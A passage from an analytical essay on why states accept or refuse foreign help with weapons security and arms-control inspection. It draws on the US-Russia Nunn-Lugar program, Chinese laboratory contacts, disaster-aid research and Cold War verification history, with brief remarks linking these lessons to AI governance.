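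Each answer may reveal little, but the giver can disclose a lot over many answers. Suppose the receiver's engineers have 16 designs that look equally good to them, and the giver knows which is best. If each reply rules out half of the remaining designs, the engineers need four replies to find it, because 2⁴ = 16. With ten replies, they could pick one design out of 1,024. A giver that answers every question will eventually disclose most of what it meant to withhold, so it has to limit the number of questions or refuse some.

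Negative guidance protects the giver's secrets much better than the receiver's. The receiver has to describe its plans in some detail before it gets any answer, while the giver never shows a drawing. The method removes the worry about a hidden switch but creates another, because an expert who says "yes, carry on" could be steering the receiver into a mistake that it may not discover for years. It works best for a receiver that already has weapons designers capable of checking the advice, as France and Russia did. It would have been less useful to a new nuclear state that needed someone to explain the basics.

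People who took part in the Russian work attribute much of its success to knowing each other personally. *The Human Dimension*, Kassianova and Hecker's introduction to the second volume of *Doomed to Cooperate*, describes the relationships and trust between the scientists as integral to the cooperation. The experts at the Stanley Foundation meeting likewise called trust between individuals indispensable and said that it takes time to develop. Participants may overrate the importance of their own friendships. Still, the way negative guidance works suggests why those friendships would matter, since a curt "no" is useful only if the person hearing it believes it.

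### Whether trust explains the difference

Writers on AI governance have started to use Ding's theory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, identifies complexity and mutual trust as his two main factors and draws lessons from them for cooperation on AI safety, including proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI." Four cases are thin evidence for these lessons. The United States provided the help in all four, and only the Russian case shows strong technical ties leading to help with a complex technology. The French case supports the same point about negative guidance, but France was an ally.

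Russia is also an awkward case because of when the assistance came. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, which left its weapons scientists demoralized and badly short of money while American funds arrived through the Nunn-Lugar program. A government in that position might let in foreign engineers whether it trusted them or not. Ding replies that the technical ties predated the collapse. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

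The reply shows that the two sides had earlier work to build on, and it helps to explain why they could move so quickly afterwards. But Hecker first visited the Russian weapons institutes in 1992, and he treats those visits as the beginning of the laboratory program. One joint experiment before the collapse does not establish whether Moscow would have opened its warhead work to Americans without the crisis. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex but did not find it, so the Chinese had less need to take risks to get help.

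Hecker says that the Americans also worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have more to learn. By the time nuclear testing stopped, the United States had carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, against about 45 for China. Two states with similar knowledge have less to lose from an exchange, because each already knows most of what the other might reveal. Parity could therefore account for some of what Ding attributes to trust. It would also explain why some Americans saw a laboratory visit by Russians as cooperation but the same visit by Chinese guests as a leak.

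In the Chinese case, politics ended the exchange before anyone could find out whether it would have led to work on the weapons. The joint projects had been running for only about two years when the Cox report appeared. In Ding's favor, American officials had refused to share PALs long before that, and in 1994 they kept weapon safety out of the program altogether. As he would expect, help with a complex technology failed while the technical ties were weak. But the ties stayed weak partly because of the State Department's limits. Hecker complains that his laboratory lost its close contacts with the Chinese weapons designers because the approved subjects did not involve them. Washington's distrust came before the weak ties and prevented the exchange that might have produced more.

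Relations between the scientists seem to have been warming. On Hecker's first visit to China in March 1994, Du Xiangwan, then a vice president of the academy in Mianyang, told him as he left that "we are writing a paper together, and today we finished the introduction." Hecker found his hosts candid and curious. This mattered little to the agencies that controlled the program, whose officials had to answer to Congress. Hu Side wanted to start again in 2004, but that did not help because General Qian still had the last word. Ding's theory requires the governments to trust each other, or at least to trust their scientists' judgment, and a friendship between laboratories does not guarantee either.

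Ding compares the cases to argue that technical trust is more than a by-product of good political relations. A skeptic could say that friendly governments allow exchanges, the exchanges go well, and the scientists later get the credit. But the Kennedy administration passed the idea of the PAL to Moscow within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were very bad. Pakistan was a US partner after September 2001 and still went without PALs.

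The Pakistani half of this answer is the stronger one. It shows that a political partnership is not enough to secure the transfer of a complex device, although the partnership was uneasy and the United States had imposed sanctions on Pakistan only three years before. The Soviet half shows that hostile governments can share a simple idea, which few people who know the history would dispute, but it doesn't show whether they can share a complex device. Good relations may be necessary for that, even if they aren't sufficient. An undated leaflet from Sandia fits that pattern, since it says the United States shared its safety principles and related technology with allies over many years and only more recently broadened the discussion to Russia.

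China's dealings with Russia would make a good further test if outsiders knew more about them. The two countries had kept their weapons programs entirely separate since they fell out in the late 1950s. Contacts between their weapons institutes resumed in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, and were still going in 2020. Hecker found from Russian sources that the work dealt mainly with science relevant to nuclear weapons and hardly touched on safety and security. But he and his colleagues suggested in their 1994 paper that China might by then have received help with PALs from Russia, though Hecker gives no further evidence for this. If it did, Russia helped a former enemy with a complex lock after only about two years of renewed contact, which would suggest that a political thaw can quickly achieve what Ding expects from a long technical exchange.

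## Sovereignty as a reason to refuse help

A government that wants a safer arsenal and has nothing in particular against the engineers offered may still refuse their help, citing sovereignty. That reason can refer to at least four different objections. A concession that resolves one may not resolve the others, so a state offering help to a rival has to find out which objection the rival has.

A state may object to having a rival's officials at a missile base even if they would learn nothing new there. The state providing help can ask permission for each visit, or accept photographs as proof of the work instead of visiting.

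A government may instead object to unequal standing. It may accept foreign experts, but not if all the visits go one way and the donor writes the plans. More money can make the problem worse, while visits in both directions, joint planning and shared costs might help. The National Research Council's *Strengthening U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) describes Russian scientists' frustration with American project managers, who gave them little or no part in defining the projects.

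A state may also worry about depending on a rival. If it guards its warheads with the rival's sensors, it will need the rival's spare parts and may not get them in a crisis. Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch in American locks is an extreme case of this worry. Equipment that the receiving state can build and repair itself is a better answer than a promise of continued supply, which the state would doubt.

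A government may also welcome the help but fear publicity, since its citizens could conclude that it can't look after its own weapons. The helper can then keep quiet about its role, or let the receiving country's own people take the credit.

Outsiders can sometimes tell which objection is real by seeing whether a state still refuses help once the cause of the objection is gone. The American program to secure the former Soviet arsenal is a useful case because its terms changed several times over two decades.

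### What the United States bought in Russia

In December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that let the Pentagon spend money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The program was named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the issue at the White House in the 1990s, recounts the program's nuclear security work in a chapter of *End of an Era*, edited by Bidgood and Potter (2021).

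Soviet nuclear security had relied on closed borders and on the KGB, which watched everyone who handled the material. When that system collapsed, it left padlocks that a bolt cutter could open and wax seals that were easy to fake. In 1992 a worker at a Russian plant stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time, and nobody noticed for months.

The United States paid for fences, sensors and alarms at warhead storage sites, armored blankets and special containers for moving warheads, a computer system to keep count of them, and a center near Moscow for training guards. It also paid Russia's costs for transporting many hundreds of warheads to dismantlement sites. During the financial crisis of 1998 and 1999, when some guards left their posts to look for food in the forest, it sent backup generators and winter uniforms. The wider program also dismantled submarines and destroyed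 chemical weapons. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near* cites a Russian Foreign Ministry figure of some $5 billion for total spending in Russia since 1992.

Russia accepted American money, but until 1994 it treated every building that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including civilian ones, as too sensitive for Americans to see. The two governments settled for demonstrating modern equipment at two sites that handled only low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. The laboratories then found a quicker way when Hecker proposed that American and Russian weapons scientists plan the work together, buy Russian equipment where it was suitable, and be flexible about access. American spending on security for nuclear material grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997.

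### Access, liability and taxes

The laboratories' methods worked even at the plants where Russia assembled and dismantled its warheads, which Russian officials had always closed to Americans. Russian technicians installed the equipment, and the Americans accepted photographs and records of its use as proof. In 1997, officials at the Department of Energy took control from the laboratories and decided to pay only for projects that Americans could inspect in person. Work at the assembly plants stopped and never resumed.

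Russia accepted help at those plants only when it came without visitors, which suggests that its objection to a foreign presence was sincere. The comparison is imperfect because Washington had also broken an agreement. Breaking it made the Russian experts who had vouched for the Americans to their own security services look foolish, and Bunn regards the decision as a betrayal of them.

In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on a "quick fix" for security at 50 Russian warhead storage sites, and the Pentagon delivered miles of fencing and hundreds of sensors. Much of it was still in warehouses years later because the two governments could not agree on access to these sites either. They eventually agreed to use a camera, kept some distance from the site in a locked box under joint seal. For an audit, they opened the box, and a Russian officer took the camera in, photographed the new fences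 and brought it back. When the Americans could not enter a building, they often gave the Russians a unique object to include in the photograph, to prove that it was new and taken in the right place.

A photograph can show that a fence exists, but not whether the guards switch off the alarms at night. Participants at a 2014 Stanley Foundation meeting valued visits partly as a chance to talk to staff and notice problems that nobody had reported. Removing the visits made the help easier to accept but somewhat less useful.

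The dispute over liability was about national standing. Under the terms Russia had accepted in 1992, it was responsible for anything that went wrong in the joint work, even deliberate sabotage by American personnel. A government short of money might sign such terms, but was likely to find them humiliating as it recovered. In the George W. Bush administration, John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, insisted on the same clause in every renewal. Two agreements lapsed as a result, according to Bunn, including the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which had covered the most sensitive work. Washington refused for years to let its lawyers remove this obstacle by rewriting a paragraph.

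Taxes and customs duties caused similar friction. The United States expected Russia to exempt its aid, presumably so that money meant for fences did not go to the Russian treasury. But taxing goods that cross the border is an ordinary power of a state, and Russian officials were slow to process the exemptions.

The concern for appearances at home was evident in early 2005, when Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defense minister, visited Washington and declared in public that Russia had not lost a gram of weapons-grade material. In private, American officials showed him satellite photographs of weak points at warhead storage sites, including trees that had fallen across fences. Ivanov went home and asked the general in charge of the warheads, who confirmed that some of the concerns were valid. Weeks later Bush and Vladimir Putin met in Bratislava and agreed to complete a list of improvements by the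 end of 2008. The two sides met the deadline in most places, and Russia added more buildings to the list.

### Why Russia stopped accepting

The main Nunn-Lugar agreement was due to expire in 2013, and in October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew it on the old terms. The Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework," according to Arms Control Today's *Nunn-Lugar Program’s Future Uncertain*. American officials said their Russian counterparts no longer needed the money and stressed the need to guard state secrets, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*. The environmental group Bellona reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, gave both reasons and added that Russia was tired of being a charity case.

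In mid-2013 the United States and Russia replaced the agreement with a protocol to an older multilateral accord on nuclear cleanup. Russia found the protocol's liability and tax provisions less objectionable. But the protocol covered only nuclear security and left out the Russian Defense Ministry, so American help with guarding warheads ended. Even on the new terms, Russia signed few contracts. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and the American sanctions that followed halted nuclear energy cooperation, which Moscow valued. Later that year Russia suspended nearly all the remaining security work.

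The war in Ukraine came too late to explain the refusal of 2012 or the lack of interest in 2013. The PIR Center, a Moscow institute that had once strongly supported the program, concluded in September 2013 that the assistance should end because it had achieved its aims. The war does explain why the work stopped so abruptly and why nobody managed to restart it.

Russia's recovered finances explain more of the refusal. The most urgent repairs were complete by then, and only small projects remained at many sites. Russian officials saw little reason to admit Americans who no longer brought much money, and called such visits "nuclear tourism." The Belfer Center's *Russia in Review* (2012) reports that the Russian government was searching its budget that October for funds to continue the disarmament projects itself. If so, it still wanted the work done but had decided to do it without American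 help. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because Putin expanded the program in 2005, when the worst of the financial crisis was well past.

Russia had worried about secrecy from the beginning, so secrecy alone can't explain the timing of its refusal. What Russia received in return for tolerating the intrusion had changed. The security services, which had always liked the visits least, had also gained influence under Putin.

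Status is the hardest of these reasons to judge. The milder terms of 2013 did not revive the work, which suggests that the humiliating clauses were not the main problem. But the new protocol still treated Russia as a recipient of American help. A separate research agreement of September 2013 came closer to a partnership, but relations broke down before anyone used it. The two countries kept removing Russian-origin uranium from reactors in third countries after 2014, which suggests that status mattered, because Russia was a provider in that work. But Russia also didn't have to open its own sites, so secrecy would explain the exception equally well.

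Most likely, Russia always disliked the program's intrusion and inequality, tolerated them while it needed the money, and stopped tolerating them when it no longer did. Better terms might have prolonged the program if Washington had offered them around 2005, when Putin was pushing the work forward, but by 2013 better terms had little effect.

### Two submarines

The Russian nuclear-powered submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea on August 12, 2000, with 118 men aboard. Britain and Norway offered help, but Russia did not accept it until August 16. Norwegian divers opened an escape hatch on August 21 and found the compartment flooded. Twenty-three men survived the initial explosions, but Russian investigators later concluded that they lived no more than about eight hours. Accepting help sooner would probably not have saved them.

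On August 4, 2005, the AS-28, a small rescue submarine with a crew of seven, became entangled off the Kamchatka peninsula. Russia asked for foreign help within about a day. Britain flew in a Scorpio, a remote-controlled underwater vehicle, which cut the submarine free on August 7 with all seven men alive.

The Kursk carried cruise missiles and reactors, and its rescuers had to open the hull. The AS-28 held far fewer secrets, and the Scorpio worked from outside. The AS-28's crew were known to be alive and running out of air. NATO and Russia had signed an agreement on submarine rescue in 2003, so Russia had an established way to ask for help. The families of the Kursk's crew had shown Putin that refusing help could damage a government's reputation more than a rescue by foreigners would.

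The same president led Russia in both cases, so the objection to foreign rescuers was not a fixed principle. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

### What research on disaster aid shows

Governments sometimes refuse help after earthquakes and floods. *Rejecting the gift horse* (2010) compiles every refusal of disaster aid between 1982 and 2006. Poorer states refused less often than richer ones, but need alone did not determine whether a state refused. Autocracies and democracies refused at similar rates. States that had recently changed their form of government were especially likely to refuse in public and insist that they could cope, a pattern that fits Russia in 2000 fairly well.

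Political scientists have since examined 66 disasters between 2004 and 2012 that each killed at least 300 people. In 32 of them, the government refused international aid as a whole or tried to. The researchers reasoned that capable governments refuse because they need little help, and that some less capable ones imitate them to look strong. Only a government with fairly substantial resources can hope to do this convincingly. As they expected, refusals were more common in countries that had large economies relative to the number of dead, and in those that spent heavily on their militaries, which the researchers took as a sign of caring about status. Both measures are rough, because a low death toll also means that a country needs less help, and high military spending may be a response to a dangerous neighbor.

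The same researchers tested whether a state benefits from refusing help. In May 2016 they had 756 Americans read about a 2005 earthquake in India, and told some of them that India had declined outside help. Those readers rated India's international status about three points higher on a 100-point scale, and their confidence that India could handle the disaster rose by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The gain in status is small, but a government loses nothing abroad by refusing unless someone finds out that the relief effort is failing. A sample of Indians who read the same information did not think better of India for refusing.

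Voters may prefer a government that accepts foreign help. Kiratli (2024), in *Voter reaction to the government's refusal of natural disaster assistance*, ran experiments in Turkey and India and found that accepting aid improved people's opinion of the government's performance. The effect came entirely from opposition voters, since the government's own supporters backed it either way. Which country offered the aid made little difference. So a leader who refuses help to protect his image at home may be misjudging the public, at least after an earthquake.

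Accepting help may lower a state's standing relative to others, which rivals care about a good deal. In *Turning the Tables*, Ferry and O'Brien-Udry told 1,532 American respondents about the United States accepting foreign aid, and varied whether the donor was Britain, China or India. They found that countries new to receiving aid lost standing relative to others, though not in absolute terms.

The findings on disaster aid don't transfer easily to a rival's weapons or AI systems. The study of 66 disasters left out cases in which a government refused one particular donor, because hostility between the two states usually explains those refusals. Those are the cases most like an American offer to Russia or China. Disaster aid also hardly tests the fear of exposure, since a foreign medical team doesn't need to know how a warhead works. And it is easier to refuse help with a badly guarded warhead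 than with a flooded city, because the flood is visible to everyone and the warhead harms nobody until something goes wrong.

In *No relief*, Grossman (2024) studied 546 disasters in lower-income countries and found that governments asked for aid in only 27% of them. They were 15 percentage points more likely to ask after sudden events, such as earthquakes, than after slow ones, such as droughts. She attributes the difference to blame. Nobody blames a government for an earthquake, but a government that asks for help in a drought admits that it failed to prevent the suffering. An unsafe warhead or a dangerous AI model is more like the drought, because people built it and could have built it better, so disaster research probably understates how reluctant a government would be to ask for help with one.

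### Terms that made help acceptable

Local manufacture and local control addressed the worry about dependence. The original Nunn-Lugar law had worked against this by requiring the Pentagon to buy American. The Russian navy's program worked better because a Russian admiral had proposed it and because the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the navy's longtime partner, was the main contractor. The institute's experts already held Russian security clearances and could argue for the work inside their own system. One participant at the Stanley Foundation meeting said a domestic security industry was among the program's most lasting results, since Russia had gone from one state-sponsored company in the field to dozens of small ones. A donor could also leave its markings off the equipment and lose only the publicity.

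Mutual visits put the two countries on a more equal footing. In the summer of 1994, a Russian deputy minister inspected plutonium security at Hanford, in Washington State, and an American team then saw the plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals. Bunn thinks this reciprocity may have helped move the stalled official talks forward. Russians eventually visited nearly all the major sites of the American weapons complex. Many in Moscow still resented the program, perhaps because the Americans continued to pay for most of it and decide how to spend the money.

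The most sensitive work got started through secret contacts. In September 1998 Byron Gardner, of the Sandia laboratory, met Admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar and, without authorization, suggested that they improve security for the Russian navy's nuclear weapons. Yurasov liked the idea but thought it too sensitive to discuss by telephone or email, so he promised to send a one-word answer after asking his commander. He replied "da" (yes), and other branches of the Russian military later asked for similar help.

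Because the work was done discreetly, politicians who knew little about it assumed the worst. Some Russian lawmakers thought the United States was buying surplus weapons uranium to disarm their country, and some American lawmakers thought Russia was spending the aid on new weapons. Bunn therefore urges governments to explain such programs to legislators and the public. This is hard to reconcile with the discretion Yurasov needed, unless officials publicize the purpose of the work but keep its sites and methods secret.

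## Why states refuse inspection and what has changed their minds

Letting Russian officers take the photographs inside warhead storage sites worked because the Americans only wanted to know whether new fences were standing. An arms inspector, by contrast, is looking for weapons that the host may have hidden, so he can't let the host choose what to photograph. But an inspector who can go anywhere will also see things outside the agreement, such as how badly the troops are trained or where the air defenses are weak.

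*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect it, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. Armed forces took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, which gives governments a strong reason to accept inspection, yet they rarely do.

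### Enough access to catch a cheat

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states are in a dispute and one of them could arm itself. Its rival could respond by attacking or by arming too, but would rather avoid the expense of either. It can instead offer better terms in the dispute in exchange for restraint. In each round, the state that could arm then decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work on weapons in secret.

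For a deal to last, inspection has to make secret work unattractive. Leaving out the discount on future rounds, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the work. G is the state's gain from having the weapon, compared with what it would get after punishment. S is the extra value that the deal creates. The rival learns of a finished weapon at once, so a state that cheats loses S whether it succeeds or the inspectors catch it first.

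Inspection also has to leave the host safe. What the inspectors learn improves their own government's chances in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, that government would do better to break the deal and use the information, and the host can't hold it to a promise not to. If inspection revealed only cheating, the two states in this model could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because the host could safely keep admitting more inspectors.

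A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. It assumes that the host loses a fixed amount of security for each unit of inspection, whereas in the full model the danger depends on what the rival would do with the information. Let m be the level of inspection, from 0 to 1, and suppose it equals the chance of catching a cheat. Cheating brings a gain of 4 and detection a penalty of 10, so inspection deters cheating only if 10m is at least 4, or m is at least 0.4. The host loses 8m in security from inspection and gains 3 from the agreement, so it accepts only if m is at most 0.375, and no level of inspection meets both requirements.

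| What changes | Lowest m that deters cheating | Highest m the host accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.375 | No |
| The security cost falls from 8m to 4m | 0.40 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The agreement is worth 4 instead of 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The penalty rises from 10 to 12 | 0.33 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Satellites already supply 0.2 of the chance of detection | 0.20 | 0.375 | Yes |

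A government that accepts inspection after years of refusing may have changed its mind because inspection now reveals less, because the agreement has become more valuable, or because its rival can now see most of what it needs from outside.

How much an inspection threatens a state's security depends largely on what other secrets inspectors might see nearby. Inspectors can check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for a bomb by visiting a few large plants, which are hard to disguise. To check a ban on turning that material into a weapon, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States. Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where it had reportedly tested explosives,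 since visits there could have helped an enemy choose targets.

### Refusals by states with no weapons to hide

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to fear that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein's regime. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. They needed to question the security office that had hidden the weapons programs, and the same office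 protected him. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American suspicion was still reasonable, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological program for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. A refusal alone doesn't show whether a state is protecting a weapon or a vulnerable leader. Coe and Vaynman make the stronger claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This is harder to accept, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the United States, which had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998.

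British ministers had a similar fear in the early 1930s, when the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would find some stocks of war material dangerously low, and that Britain could tolerate the shortage only as long as other countries didn't know about it. Ministers were particularly worried about France, which Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend against a German attack. Inspection would have shown how little that promise was worth. A government may therefore want to keep inspectors out because of what its allies would learn.

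The same governments did agree to limit battleships without inspection, in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

An aircraft factory was much harder to judge from outside than a shipyard because it could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines this problem across 24 military technologies. Since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, the paper compares them on two more specific features. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they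 came to check.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Agreements rely on spying or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | States need intrusive inspection but can usually tolerate it: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

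Nuclear technology shows why a state may tolerate an intrusive inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, so only someone inside can tell what the plant is doing. But the plant is separate from the rest of the armed forces, so inspecting it reveals little about them. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from civilian nuclear plants. They accepted inspection anyway, partly because it would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

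Limits on weapons in space, by contrast, became harder to verify. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from one that might carry a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring satellite inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

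This classification is a useful guide to where inspection will be difficult, but the evidence is uneven. The 24 technologies produce 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. Only two cases involve technologies with few uses and an easily recognizable military version, while 16 involve technologies with many uses and a recognizable military version. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement on a technology with many uses and a military version that is hard to recognize, and it has no inspections.

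### Inspection as espionage, 1955 to 1963

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed this "Open Skies" proposal as espionage.

He had a point, because Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and published maps, while American planners had no comparable sources on the Soviet Union. The overflights would have shown those planners what to target. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, identified this as the main Soviet objection to inspection. It also listed a second objection, that Soviet leaders did not want anyone on their territory whose authority they did not control.

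American officials understood the trade-off too. A 1951 CIA study warned that more thorough and unrestricted inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would put more American secrets at risk. It recommended keeping technical specifications out of any inspection, although this would also leave the United States knowing less about Soviet weapons.

The Soviet government accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets and they posed little risk. Under the Antarctic Treaty, which it signed in 1959, each party may inspect the others' research stations. It was more resistant to inspections inside the Soviet Union, which the Americans and British wanted as part of a ban on nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send teams to examine suspicious sites. Soviet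 negotiators accepted that visits could supply missing information but wanted them to be voluntary, because compulsory visits could be used for spying.

By 1962 the quarrel had narrowed to the number of inspections each year. In December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said this would be about enough, but Dean maintained he had mentioned eight to ten. In February 1963 the Americans came down to seven, and the Soviets stayed at three. That spring Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more.

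The difference between three and seven inspections a year was probably not decisive for catching cheats. If 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test, seven inspections chosen at random would have a 10% chance of finding it, and three would have about a 4% chance. Analysts would choose better than at random, but a government planning a secret test would have had more to fear from the risk of a visit than from any fixed number of visits. Four more short trips to remote places would not have endangered the Soviet Union much more than the first three.

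The number of inspections mattered more in domestic politics. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Khrushchev had already used up some of his political standing by offering three. Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off causes such domestic disputes, because without it either government could have accepted whatever inspections its rival's hawks demanded. This explains why Moscow did not agree to seven, but not why Washington did not settle for three. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from outside each other's territory.

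### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their long-range missile and bomber numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. A senior American official later admitted that the inspections were hardly more acceptable to the Americans, who feared that visits would reveal details of their warheads.

Eight years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two governments agreed to limits that closely resembled the freeze and required no inspection. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to satellites. American satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

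Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets, although Jane Vaynman is an author of both articles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space missions and tested its military missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so even a good photograph could not show which use a rocket was for. By 1971 the missiles stood in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and used separate launch sites. American intelligence estimates from the time support this account. But analysts could only recognize a silo if a satellite had photographed it, so the agreement probably depended on both the satellites and the changes in the rockets.

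### What changed in Moscow in 1986

The Soviet government first accepted compulsory inspection of military activity on its own territory in a negotiation about conventional forces. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, debated whether to let foreigners inspect Soviet troops in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized some divisions were and "see all that shame." The political members outvoted him and sent him to Stockholm, where 35 states were negotiating on military activities in Europe, to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection.

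Under the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, any of the 35 states could demand to inspect a suspicious military activity, and the host could not refuse. Up to four inspectors would arrive within 36 hours of the request and leave within another 48. The host could keep them out of defense installations and other sensitive places. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had offered in 1962. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

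The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so the two sides could not count them by satellite as they had counted silos. Inspectors therefore checked the initial declarations, watched crews destroy the missiles, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits afterwards.

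The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 missile and would go on making the permitted SS-25. The missiles shared a first stage and looked much alike in their canisters. If American inspectors had opened every canister, they would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. The negotiators agreed to station inspectors permanently at the factory gate, with a scanner that measured only enough of a missile to tell the two types apart. Soviet officials later accused the Americans of recording images a few centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

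Coe and Vaynman argue that the Soviets changed their minds mainly because they reassessed how much harm inspection would do. By 1986 several Soviet agencies had concluded that earlier fears were exaggerated. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that the old resistance had largely been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Exposure would embarrass the generals more than it would endanger the country, and it would give Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, better oversight of his own armed forces.

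The record of the Politburo debate is strong evidence for this account because it includes the objection and identifies who overruled it. But Shevardnadze had won the argument and had reason to describe his opponents as men protecting their jobs. Gorbachev also badly wanted to reduce military spending, which made the agreement more valuable to him. In the worked example, that would make a deal possible even if inspection revealed as much as before. We can't cleanly separate the two causes with this evidence.

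Later leaders in Moscow and Washington were free to judge inspection differently from Gorbachev and Reagan. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* reports that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after invading Ukraine.

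### Washington reads its own proposal again

In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators demanded inspections "anywhere, any time," of almost any site connected with missiles. They could safely demand this as long as Moscow was certain to reject it. According to one study that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States sometimes tried to claim the moral high ground by proposing inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself.

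In 1984 the Defense Department wanted the American draft of a chemical weapons treaty to offer unimpeded inspection of all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could then enter a secret American site just by filing a complaint. They did not think the United States should propose terms it could not accept itself.

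In 1987 the Soviets began to propose more intrusive inspections than the Americans. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation at the INF talks, pointed out that Washington wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while Moscow proposed to let them inside. Some of the Soviet offers may have been bluffs, but the papers of an adviser to Gorbachev show that the Soviet government had seriously considered inspections of missile factories.

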